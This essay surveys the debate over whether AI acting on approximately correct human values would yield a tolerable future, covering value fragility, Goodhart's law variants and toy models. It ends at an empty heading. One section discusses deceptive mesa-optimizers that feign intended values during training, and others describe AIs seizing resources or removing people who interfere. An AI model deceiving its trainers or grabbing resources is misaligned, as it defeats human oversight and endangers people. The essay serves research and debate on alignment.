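# Optimization strength and whether approximately correct human values stay tolerable

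## What the dispute is about

AI systems increasingly learn what people want from examples of human judgment rather than from rules written by programmers, and what they learn is an approximation. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a very powerful AI acting on such an approximation would produce a somewhat imperfect future or a ruined one. Much of the argument is about value fragility, the claim that optimizing hard for slightly different values leads to very different futures.

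Suppose developers train an AI on a huge record of human judgments about which lives people would want to lead, which laws they think fair, and which towns they like to live in. The AI learns human values about as well as a good model learns any ordinary concept. It agrees with human judges nearly all the time and is occasionally wrong, mostly on odd cases. It then comes to run most of the economy and decides how people use land, energy and eventually other planets according to those learned values. The dispute is about whether that future would be tolerable, meaning acceptable by human standards and clearly better than extinction, though not the best achievable. One side thinks it probably would be, since an AI that is nearly right about what people value should bring about a nearly right world. The other side replies that an AI with so much power searches an enormous range of possible worlds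 for the one that scores highest, and that the highest-scoring world is likely to be one the AI badly misjudges.

### The terms

A utility function assigns a score to each state of the world. For example, it might give 80 points to a town with short commutes and 50 to the same town with long ones. The true utility function, written U, represents what people would value. U is an idealization, because nobody has written it down and people disagree with each other and often with themselves, but a learned score can only be wrong relative to some such standard. A proxy is the score that an AI pursues, or trains on, in place of U. A town-planning AI, for instance, might use its prediction of how residents will rate a plan in a survey. An AI has approximate values if it learned its proxy from human data and the proxy matches human judgment in most cases but not all.

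A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest score it can find. Given a million town plans, it builds the top-scoring one, even if that plan scores only slightly higher than the next and looks like no town that has ever existed. Optimization strength is how much a process favors high-scoring options over those that would have come up anyway. A planner who takes the best of a billion drafts optimizes much more strongly than one who takes the best of three. A maximizer can therefore still optimize a proxy weakly if it has only three drafts to choose from.

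Goodhart's law is the observation that when someone optimizes a measure of a goal, the measure tends to stop tracking the goal. Test scores, for instance, are some evidence of learning until teachers start drilling pupils for the test.

With these terms one can write down the quantity at issue. Let *w\** be the state of the world that scores highest on U among all those the AI could bring about, and let *ŵ* be the state that scores highest on the proxy. The regret of a maximizer that follows the proxy is then

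U(*w\**) − U(*ŵ*),

the true utility lost by optimizing the wrong score. Hardly anyone expects this to be zero. The hopeful view is that U(*ŵ*) stays above the line of the tolerable, and the bleak view is that it falls far below.

### Yudkowsky's claim

The best-known statement of the bleak view is older than the systems to which people now apply it. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of disaster from advanced AI. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that any future not shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth." By metamorals he means, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

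His main example is a mind that has every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach. Even if the experience is excellent by every other human standard, the future is almost worthless because nothing else ever happens.

Yudkowsky explains this behavior using a standard problem in AI. An agent that does not know which of its options is best should try a number of them for a while (exploration) and then keep taking the best one it has found (exploitation). Human boredom is different because it makes people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a quirk of human evolution. He argues that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as efficiency requires and spend the rest of time on exploitation. Such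 a mind would not notice that its utility function was mistaken and rewrite it, because it would lack the values that condemn the repetition.

The post gives two more examples with the same structure. In one, a mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but gives no weight to whether anyone has really discovered, loved or helped anything. In the other, a mind values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether the second kind of mind is possible.

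Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one possible loss that would destroy all value, but he says outright that not every loss would. In a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three on a short list of qualities whose individual loss would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these few. That leaves room for a good deal of error in other values. In *Value is Fragile*, he also welcomes a galaxy of beings who look nothing like humans and pursue pleasures that no human could follow, so he does not require the future to be familiar.

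Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim elsewhere. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if one began to mutate an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value created by an AI following it would fall off rapidly. This claim is about small errors in general, and three examples in which a mind lacks one whole component of value do not establish it. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites here, objects that the examples are all rather specific ways of being slightly wrong.

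The 2009 post claims less about AI than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky mentions superintelligence and uses the stock example of a paperclip maximizer, a machine that takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. But he does not claim that anyone will build a maximizer and give it a formula for human values, or that machine learning would fail to pick those values up. His thesis is about whatever goal system steers the future, which could be an AI, a government or the descendants of present-day humans. He also says that three quarters of his earlier posts go into defending the thesis and that he is only delivering the conclusion. A doubter therefore has to look elsewhere for the argument, because the post itself offers only the thesis and three illustrations.

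It also doesn't follow that a future holds almost nothing of worth just because nobody has optimized it for human values. Plenty of things are decent without anyone having optimized them. The conclusion would follow with an added premise that even a passable world by human standards takes matter and energy that would serve most other goals better if used differently. That premise is plausible enough if the goal is to make paperclips, but much less obvious if the goal already closely resembles human values, which is the case in dispute. Some of the first readers saw that the argument needed more. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one agreed that relentlessly optimizing a carelessly chosen value function would probably yield a dull universe, but thought that relentless optimization of a single function requires one agent with an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everybody else. Another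 complained that the central claim had no definite meaning until someone specified how to sample from the space of possible utility functions.

### Fragile to what?

The second complaint is fundamental because fragility is a measure of sensitivity. It describes how much better or worse the future becomes when the motives of whoever steers it change and everything else is held fixed. Asking simply whether human values are fragile is like asking whether a bridge is safe without mentioning the load. The question has no answer until one specifies the errors, the optimizer and the standard for judging outcomes.

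An AI whose score leaves out conscious experience differs from one whose score slightly underrates music, though each score contains, in a sense, one mistake. It is also unclear what makes a mistake small. Two descriptions of a good life may look almost identical to a person but be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or look very different to a person but be close together in the network.

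The outcome depends just as much on the optimizer. A maximizer takes the option with the highest score, while a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary options, so the two may bring about very different worlds from the same flawed score. The surrounding society matters too. A society that already knew how to manage the effects of machine learning would have lost less of its attention to recommendation algorithms, and the same flaws in those algorithms would have done it less harm.

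Whether a future counts as tolerable depends on the standard of comparison. A future that loses nine tenths of the achievable value would count as a catastrophe compared with what was possible, but it can still be wonderful compared with any life people have led so far.

Much of the disagreement over whether value is fragile comes from different assumptions about how AI will develop. Someone who pictures a single maximizer taking over the world within days will call value fragile, while someone who pictures many AI systems arriving over decades, each under some pressure to behave well, will deny it. The two might agree entirely about how accurate the learned values are.

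The version that worries people most, which Carlsmith describes as the broad lesson readers take from Yudkowsky, is that extreme optimization for a "slightly-wrong utility function" tends to lead to valueless or horrible outcomes. The closest thing to a formal argument for it that he has found is extremal Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law in which optimization reaches unusual states where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. He does not consider that argument airtight. He also points out that it isn't specific to machines. If slight differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimization, then slight differences between two people's values should be ruinous too, and each person's ideal future should look nearly worthless to the other.

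Whether fragility would set people against each other also depends on whether different minds would arrive at the same values if they reflected for long enough. This question is easy to confuse with fragility itself. Two people with somewhat different convictions might converge after enough thought, in which case they would not end up in conflict even if value is fragile. Or they might never converge, but still find each other's ideal futures acceptable because value is not fragile. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating an ideal experience forever, or with bliss inside a simulation. If they would still think so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are in effect paperclip maximizers. Carlsmith calls the hope that reflection would bring everybody to the same values a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The two questions are also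 separate for an AI with approximately correct values. Reflection might correct the AI's errors or make them worse, but neither possibility settles how much harm a given error does once the AI optimizes for it.

### Knowing values and acting on them

An AI can know what people value and not act on it. This distinction became pressing when language models turned out to be good at common sense. In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagined a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a building and throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, plainly understands such a request. Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* sketches the resulting exchange in what he calls a very rough caricature. Critics said that MIRI's researchers should now admit that the problem was easier than they had thought. The researchers answered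 that they had never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and that the difficulty lay in getting it to care about them. Barnett insists that he is not accusing MIRI of having predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* cites AI systems' understanding of human concepts as a reason to doubt the core argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Developers begin by training current systems on a vast amount of human writing, so these systems have to learn very early what people mean by helpfulness or honesty. The essay also acknowledges that a system could understand these words and still have no motive to be helpful or honest.

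Both sides of the dispute suppose, for the sake of argument, that developers have succeeded in getting an AI to act on roughly the right values. This assumption is about what the AI acts on, not just what it knows. A model that answers moral questions well has information about U somewhere inside it, but its answers do not show which score determines its actions. An AI that knows human values perfectly but pursues something unrelated would also be dangerous, but it cannot test whether approximately right values are good enough, because its proxy is not approximately right.

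Even on that supposition, they disagree about whether learned values would hold up under optimization. Image models produce convincing human faces although nobody ever wrote down what a face is, but it is uncertain whether a learned idea of a good future would hold up equally well when an AI looks for the highest-scoring example of it. They also disagree about what kind of error to expect, since a score that is a little wrong everywhere behaves quite differently from one that is almost always right and very occasionally wrong by an enormous margin. A further question is whether learned values would give no weight to some things people care about, and whether an optimizer would then use those things up. Researchers have measured how a learned score and the intended goal diverge as models train harder against the score, but it is unclear how far those results apply to much more capable systems.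 It is also unclear whether such systems would optimize as hard as a maximizer does, and whether people would notice mistakes and correct them before an AI's values became permanent. Some of the disagreement is about what "tolerable" means, or how far below the best achievable a future can fall before it counts as a ruin.

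## The case that approximate values usually suffice

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has given the fullest defense of the hopeful view. She sketched it in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019) and expanded it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps she sees in the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. The argument is that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that their goals will probably be bad, and that they will be able to take control from people. Grace doubts every step, and in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, she said that the step about bad goals is maybe where she feels most hopeful.

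Grace hopes for a future that people would recognize as "a wondrous utopia", though not the best one they could have designed with thousands of years to think about it. In the 2019 post she bases this hope partly on people having time to correct an AI before its values become permanent. But she also thinks that slightly wrong values would not obviously destroy everything of worth even if an AI took over suddenly. She does not conclude that AI is safe, and in the interview she recalled once estimating a 19 percent chance that the world would be destroyed and said her estimate might have risen since.

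### Human values as a region

The fragility claim measures an AI's values against a single correct standard, U. Grace replies that there is no single set of human values. People would probably still differ somewhat however long they reflected. If every possible set of values is a point in a space, with similar sets close together, then the values of actual people cover a region rather than a single point.

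Grace argues that if an AI's values fall inside that region, a future under the AI is no worse in expectation than one under some other human. Someone who would accept a future shaped by strangers therefore has no special reason to reject one shaped by that AI. She also argues that the values a person reaches after long reflection may depend on fairly arbitrary things, such as which arguments they hear first. A slightly misaligned AI might therefore hold exactly the values its own designer would have reached by a different route.

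Grace adds a larger region around this one, made up of values that incentives can keep from causing serious harm. Most cruel people do little serious harm most of the time, because it isn't in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for very capable AIs than for people, but not empty.

Critics therefore cannot establish that AI will lead to catastrophe just by showing that nobody can align it perfectly. They have to show that developers will give AI values too far from human ones, and nobody knows how far is too far. If Grace is right, the world might contain many superintelligent systems with imperfect values, and nobody could tell from a system's intentions alone whether it was an AI or a person.

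The comparison with rule by other people reassures only those who would find such rule acceptable. Grace notes an exception: a person might lose a great deal if their own values would produce a vastly better future than anyone else's and they had expected to steer some small share of it. She thinks it is not obvious that either condition holds, and that anyone who believes both do has more general problems to worry about than AI. A commenter on Grace's post objected that it matters where in the human range an AI's values fall. An AI that took on its makers' values might ignore much of humanity while staying within the range. The range also includes people restrained only by incentives, and those incentives might not restrain an AI that ran most of the economy.

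The shape of the acceptable region matters as well as its size. In a footnote, Grace allows that the acceptable distance may differ from one direction to another, and could even be zero in some. This concession is larger than it looks, because a region with no width in some directions would be flat, like a sheet of paper, and nearly every imperfect learner would miss it, however close it came.

Human disagreement cannot rule this out, because it is evidence of tolerance only on questions where people differ. People disagree about how to weigh liberty against equality, so an AI can probably err somewhat on that question without ruining anything. But hardly anyone is indifferent to whether the future contains conscious beings, so we can learn little from human disagreement about how much error would be safe there.

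### How far off learned values would be

Grace uses *d* for the distance between human values and the values that an AI acquires when developers train it to have human-like goals. Her case requires *d* to be smaller than the acceptable distance in whichever direction the AI errs. She knows of two things that increase *d*. First, an AI learns from a finite number of examples, so what it learns will not fit the true function exactly. Second, training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values. Leaving that second possibility aside, she finds it plausible that *d* is very small.

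One argument that approximate values usually suffice is that more data shrinks the error in them. Ten million judgments about how to divide an inheritance, including cases with estranged children and deathbed promises, are compatible with far fewer ideas of fairness than ten judgments are.

Her other reason is that people may also learn many of their values from examples. Children pick up ideas of fairness from thousands of incidents, and no two children see the same ones. If this causes much of the variation in adults' values, an AI that learns in a similar way should differ from people by about as much as they differ from each other, which would put its values within or near the human range. Developers could probably make the AI learn more accurately than a child if they wanted to. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace compares such an AI to a genie that has watched someone make many good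 trips to a café and does the same again, whereas the genies of older stories had only the wording of a wish to follow.

But more data does not remove every kind of error. If people consistently give the suffering of distant strangers half the weight they would give it on reflection, an AI that learns from their behavior will learn the halved weight, and ten times as many examples will only make it more confident in the wrong figure. The same commenter on Grace's post pointed out that behavior can reflect errors and accidents as well as values. Grace does not include this problem in her two reasons for a large *d*.

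Grace's comparison with children answers part of this worry, since children learn from the same flawed record and mostly grow up to have acceptable values. But children also share innate drives such as fear and sympathy, and Yudkowsky would add boredom. If examples supply only part of human values, the values of a learner without those drives might differ from ours more than people's values differ from one another's. Grace makes her point conditional on people getting a substantial part of their values from examples, and it is only as strong as that assumption.

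Nobody can measure *d* directly either, because nobody has written U down. A person can easily see that a generated face has three eyes, but can't check a learned idea of a good future in the same way. Readers of the 2019 post disagreed about this. Some treated the question as a forecast of how closely machines would come to share human concepts. An opponent compared AI safety to building the world's largest bridge, where an engineer would want simulations of the new design no matter how many earlier bridges had stayed up. Grace's forecast can reasonably lower someone's estimate of the danger, but it gives developers no way to tell whether a particular system is close enough.

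### Boredom and noses

Grace replies separately to Yudkowsky's example of the mind without boredom. She thinks it shows only that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which she finds a strange thing to call fragility. In her view, the example implies little about smaller errors, which are the kind she expects from a system trained on a great deal of data to imitate something.

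Grace compares values to faces. One could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But leaving out the nose is the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory, just as people might leave out boredom when writing down human values from memory. Grace guesses that writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote. Image models learn from photographs instead. Grace shows eight machine-generated portraits that she says she did not select, and reports that almost none of the faces from the same website are obviously misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She finds it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as such models learn faces would carry them out better than she does. Critics answer that producing a typical face is a different task from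 searching for the most face-like image possible.

Even writing human values down may work better than its reputation suggests. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace observes that the familiar failures come from a writer spending an hour imagining how someone careless might go wrong. She can imagine a hundred people getting quite close if they spent a hundred years on a detailed description, though she doubts that they or a learning system would arrive at exactly human values.

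A small calculation illustrates her distinction between omitting a value and misweighting it. Suppose an AI divides resources between novelty and comfort, giving a share *v* to novelty and 1 − *v* to comfort. Let the true value of the result be

U = 2√(*v*(1 − *v*)).

An even split scores 1, and a split that gives either good nothing scores 0. If the AI maximizes a proxy of the same form but with weight *a* on novelty instead of the correct 0.5, *v*^*a* × (1 − *v*)^(1 − *a*), it will choose *v* = *a*. An AI that uses a weight of 0.45 gives novelty 45 percent of the resources and achieves a true value of about 0.995, so a ten percent error in the weight reduces the value by half a percent. An AI that uses a weight of zero gives novelty nothing and achieves a true value of zero. Both AIs are maximizers, so in this example the kind of error matters far more than how hard the AI optimizes.

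Whether a learner would avoid omissions depends on what its data contain. Boredom is a favorable case for Grace, since people often complain about it and the data describe many tedious jobs and lonely confinements. Consciousness is a harder case because nearly every life in the data is conscious, so a learner sees few examples of what is lost without it.

### The challenge to name a catastrophe

Grace says she does not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks what utility function could be close enough to a human one for an AI to acquire it through a lot of training, yet still be an absolute disaster. Her examples are an AI with a slightly different concept of justice and an AI that values satisfaction a little more relative to joy than it should. She plainly doubts that either would be a moral disaster, even on a cosmic scale. She offers the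 challenge only as minor additional evidence, which seems right, because people may fail to think of an example just because they have explored few of the possibilities.

Her own third candidate is more worrying. An AI might infer from how much people leave undone that they want the world kept much as it is, and suppress any attempt to improve it. It could learn this error directly from its data, since the human record is full of inaction that often reflects tiredness or lack of means. A world frozen in its present state would still be much better than extinction, but its inhabitants would lose nearly everything they might have achieved.

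Readers of the 2019 post suggested other cases, some of them from moral philosophy. According to person-affecting views, roughly, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, so creating additional happy people does not in itself improve the world. Philosophers also disagree about whether enough trivial harms, such as specks of dust in people's eyes, could add up to something worse than one person's torture. Two people can agree about almost everything in daily life and still disagree on these questions, and an AI deciding whether to fill other planets with people would have to act on some answer. Many people might regard its choice as catastrophic. But since thoughtful people hold each of these views, the AI could give either answer and stay inside Grace's region. These cases show that a small difference in values can have large consequences, but they do not show that an AI's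 mistakes would be worse than another person's convictions.

Another suggestion is that an AI that updates its goals whenever people's values change might pressure people to adopt simpler values that are easier to learn. It would be making the subtle mistake of not distinguishing values people come to freely from values it has pushed on them. In ordinary cases this distinction would make little difference, because no single system has yet had much power to reshape what everyone wants.

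The example of novelty and comfort also provides a counterargument if the AI gets the form of the function wrong. Suppose it does not realize that people need both goods and simply adds them up, scoring each split as 0.98*v* + 1.02(1 − *v*). This score differs from U by less than 0.03 for every split that gives novelty between 40 and 60 percent, so an AI that had seen only such splits would have little reason to doubt it. But the score is highest when comfort gets everything, where U is zero. Grace could reply that people have also recorded what they think of lives without novelty, so a well-trained AI would have learned about that end of the range. This reply works within the range of human experience, but it helps less with worlds unlike any that people have lived in, and a powerful optimizer might well prefer those worlds.

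### Systems that hide other goals

Grace's argument covers imperfect learning and explicitly leaves out deception. Training might produce what she calls a misaligned mesa-optimizer, a system that has acquired its own goal, understands its situation, and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act. That goal could be almost anything, so she accepts that *d* is probably unacceptably large if the problem is real.

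Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, explained why in a comment on the 2019 post. He thought her argument mostly held for a system that had honestly adopted a proxy for the intended goal. In such a system, a bad goal leads to bad behavior, which training corrects, and this puts pressure on the goal. A deceptive system behaves well whatever its goal is, so there is no reason to expect its goal to be close to the intended one. Hubinger added that an honest system with a slightly wrong goal might turn deceptive after its release if it came to see deception as useful. Its values would presumably still be close to human ones, but they would be much harder to correct.

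Grace has doubts about the usual account of how deception would arise, in which a system plays along during training so that its developers will not destroy it. She pointed out in the Hear This Idea interview that training alters a system's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) whether the system answers well or badly, so it cannot survive unchanged by behaving well. It would have to prefer one set of changes to another, which might require it to understand how its own mind works. She also noted that language models reasoned better when prompted to reason aloud, which suggested that they would struggle to run a separate, hidden train of thought. But she granted that good behavior might lead to smaller changes or an earlier end to training, and said that she did not know the details well enough to comment with authority. Her point about reasoning aloud applies only to systems similar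 to the models of 2023.

Hubinger has since lowered his estimate of the risk that training a model purely to predict text would give it hidden goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he puts the risk at 1 to 5 percent, down from 5 to 10 percent. He had argued that this kind of training should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and this has held true as models have grown. The revision supports Grace's case only a little, because Hubinger never thought that most of the difficulty came from this risk.

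Others deny that *d* would be small even for a system that hides nothing. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares argues against expecting trained minds to care about what their developers train them to care about. He expects them to care about things that merely went along with success in training, in "weird and specific ways". He compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like ice cream frozen but not melted.

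Soares and Grace rely on different comparisons. If training an AI resembles bringing up a child among examples of good conduct, its values should end up close to those of the people around it. If training resembles natural selection, its values could end up far from theirs. Today's language models fit neither comparison neatly. Developers can reward a model for acting on concepts it already understands, though it may still not come to care about them. Evolution could not give early humans a concept of reproductive fitness and then reward them for caring about it.

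## The case that strong optimization ruins approximate values

The main argument on the bleak side does not depend on learned values being far from human ones. One can grant Grace that a well-trained AI would agree with people about nearly every case they could put to it, and still expect disaster once the AI has the power to remake the world. The argument has four premises:

1. The proxy matches human values closely on familiar states of the world.
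2. A powerful optimizer searches far beyond familiar states.
3. Among unfamiliar states, the ones with the highest scores are disproportionately ones that the proxy overrates.
4. Resources are scarce, so whatever the proxy underweights gives way to what it rewards more.

The conclusion is that the AI will choose a state that scores very well on the proxy but that people would find poor or even worthless. Yudkowsky, Soares and the UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell have each defended parts of this argument, and some of Grace's critics have used it against her.

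### Familiar and unfamiliar states

Both sides accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the proxy matches human values on familiar states, but they disagree about how much this matters. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts values with beliefs. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which events then expose. But reality "doesn't 'hit back'" at a utility function that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Many different functions fit the same cases, and the data can't distinguish between them without cases where the functions give different results.

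Moral theories show the same pattern. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that under nearly every moral theory, stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, because people built the theories to fit judgments like these. The theories disagree at the extremes. Alexander jokes that utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible, leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, while a religious morality leads to people singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. An AI that had learned either theory would pass any test drawn from daily life.

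A system that can only answer letters has few ways to behave strangely, but an AI with more options could leave familiar states. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI's good behavior in training is fairly weak evidence of what it will do once it is smarter, has "an enormously wider option space" and can reshape the world.

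Some of Grace's critics add that people will ask AI to do things nobody has managed, such as preventing all disease. A system that succeeds must, almost by definition, use a method that no human has found. Competition makes the tasks harder still, because if one party wins elections with an AI that places advertisements, its rival needs an AI that can beat that one.

This supports a weaker claim than the premise, though. An AI may develop a vaccine that no human would have found, but the world would stay much the same apart from the loss of a disease. The premise requires an AI that compares whole futures and is free to pick one unlike anything in its training. Whether developers will build such systems is a separate question from whether they will build very capable ones.

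### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, only some of which would ruin a future. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a measure is imperfect. If a score equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest score also favors errors that raise the score, so the chosen option's true value is usually lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.

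Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization reaches states where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that measure wind speed well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond their design limits. Damage predictions based on these readings will work well except in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score an AI's outputs. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting for its score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

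Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI that deliberately manipulated its own score would be another example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves this form out of its results because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately.

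### When the tails come apart

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of these to mistake for the danger. Two traits can be closely correlated across a population while different people hold the records, a statistical pattern known as the tails coming apart. For example, fast sprinters tend to be good long jumpers because both events reward explosive legs, but when Usain Bolt set the 100 metres record of 9.58 seconds in 2009, Mike Powell held the long-jump record.

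An example shows how little harm this does. Suppose that in a city of a million adults, sprinting and jumping ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. The fastest sprinter will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average at sprinting, but can be expected to be only about 3.9 above average at jumping. Roughly fifty people in the city jump at least that well. Someone who had to choose a jumper by testing only sprinting would probably miss the best jumper but still get one of the best in the city.

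If learned values went wrong only in this way, Grace would have little to fear. The AI would overrate the future it chose, but that future would still be excellent. *Embedded Agency* says this form seems the easiest to beat, because an agent that knows roughly how noisy its score is can discount the score to match. The discount corrects the agent's expectations, and the highest-scoring option is usually still the best choice.

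The bleak argument therefore needs extremal Goodhart, where more optimization can make the outcome worse. A toy model shows how. Let P be the proxy's score and U the true utility, measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let them have a correlation of 0.8 across ordinary states. Now add a physical limit that no ordinary state comes near: no state is possible if

P² + U² > 100.

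An AI that picks the state with the highest P from a thousand random states will get a P of about 3.2 and a U of about 2.6. Searching harder improves both, until P reaches about 7.8 and U about 6. Beyond that point, the limit forces U down as P rises. A state with a P of 9 can have a U of at most 4.4, and the only state with a P of 10 has a U of zero, the same as an average state. Developers who tested the proxy on a million ordinary states would find the correlation of 0.8 and no sign of the limit.

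The average state in the model might be a tolerable place to live, but Carlsmith explains a harsher version of the argument. Once the correlation has broken down completely, the highest possible proxy score is no evidence about a state's true utility, so you should expect a state with that score to be as good as one picked at random. If the search covers every possible arrangement of matter and energy, a random state is a lifeless jumble. Without this last step, the chosen state would be overrated but not necessarily worthless, and the step requires the correlation to vanish rather than weaken. Carlsmith notes that anyone making the argument still has to explain when and why the correlation would break down.

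Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this could happen. In one, the learner uses too simple a formula, like someone who fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. In the other, the learner's formula is right for the region it has seen, but a different one applies outside it. Grace hopes that more data will shrink the error, but more examples from that region may help only in the first case, by revealing the curve. They cannot reveal a formula that applies only elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behavior can change sharply as a system scales up.

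Causal and adversarial Goodhart could also do great damage, but they are less relevant to this dispute. A causal failure can happen to a weak optimizer as easily as to a strong one. An adversarial failure requires an agent with different goals, and in Grace's case the AI has honestly adopted nearly human goals.

### What the score leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to the Edge.org discussion "The Myth of AI", Russell (2014) considered a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

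Suppose an AI runs the farms in a valley and is scored only on the harvest. Extra river water on the fields adds grain, and water left in the river adds nothing to the score, so the AI keeps pumping until the river is dry or the crops can use no more. Russell's "often" is important because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if moving it helps with something the score counts. The score also omits the color of the barns, but the AI will leave it alone because repainting them would not produce any grain. Later theorems make such conditions precise.

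Control over resources helps an AI achieve nearly any goal. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell argues that an AI's utility function may not match human values perfectly, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) illustrates the point with an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. This AI does best by turning everything available into computers and removing anyone who might interfere.

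That AI shares no values with people, so the example is weak evidence about an AI that shares most of them. An AI with approximate values would want people around, and the competition for resources would be between things people care about. If it underrated wilderness, for example, it might replace forests with housing. How much forest would survive depends on how the AI's score combines the two goods, as in the case of novelty and comfort.

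Could developers avoid the problem by giving an AI modest targets? *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* tests Russell's remark on an AI that makes widgets. The conventional method yields 10, an efficient one 15, and taking over the world 10⁶⁰. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has an obvious reason to take over, whereas one that wants exactly 15 seems to have none. But if production varies by chance and the AI's score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets, its expected score is

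−variance(*v*) − (average of *v* − 15)².

After getting the average right, the AI can still raise its score by reducing the variance. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, or remove people who could disrupt production. These gains shrink toward zero as output becomes steadier, so a small penalty for interfering with the world could outweigh them. A maximizer without that penalty in its score would still pursue them.

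### Near misses in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning against the hope that an AI with partly human values would at least leave people a share of the future. They reject the idea that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI that gave the whole of human values a tiny weight might spend a billionth of the universe on a good life for people. If it held only some pieces of human values, they argue, nothing would guarantee anyone a good life, however heavily it weighted those pieces.

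They return to Yudkowsky's old example of a mind that lacks only the desire for novelty, but now call it implausible, because engineers who could load every other value could almost surely keep the AI from acting before they had finished. Their other example is an AI with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. It might pursue its strange curiosity without being conscious, and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, much as a conservationist with enough power might edit agonizing parasites out of nature. The worry is that preferences interact, so even a real wish to preserve people might not preserve them as they are if the AI also had preferences about how they should be.

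Yudkowsky and Soares list ways things could go wrong even if an AI did care a little about "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish within some energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might move everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the environment became a permanent dictator. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target and that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic.

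The list shows that the phrase has many bad readings, but the number of possible mistakes doesn't determine how likely a trained AI is to make one. Human writing is full of warnings about careless wishes, and an AI that learned from that writing what people want would presumably learn the warnings too. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI could know the warnings without caring about them. Some of the outcomes would also be much worse than others. Permanent rule by the values of the 2020s would frustrate later generations, but many people would rank it far above extinction.

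In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares take a more moderate position than "any error is fatal." They write that human values need not be loaded so perfectly that nobody should ever try. In principle, developers could point an AI at whatever people want, or would want if they were wiser and knew more, without listing every desire and its weight. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is out of reach with present methods, which grow AI systems rather than crafting them, and much less important in practice than getting an AI to let people correct it.

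### What would make the premises false

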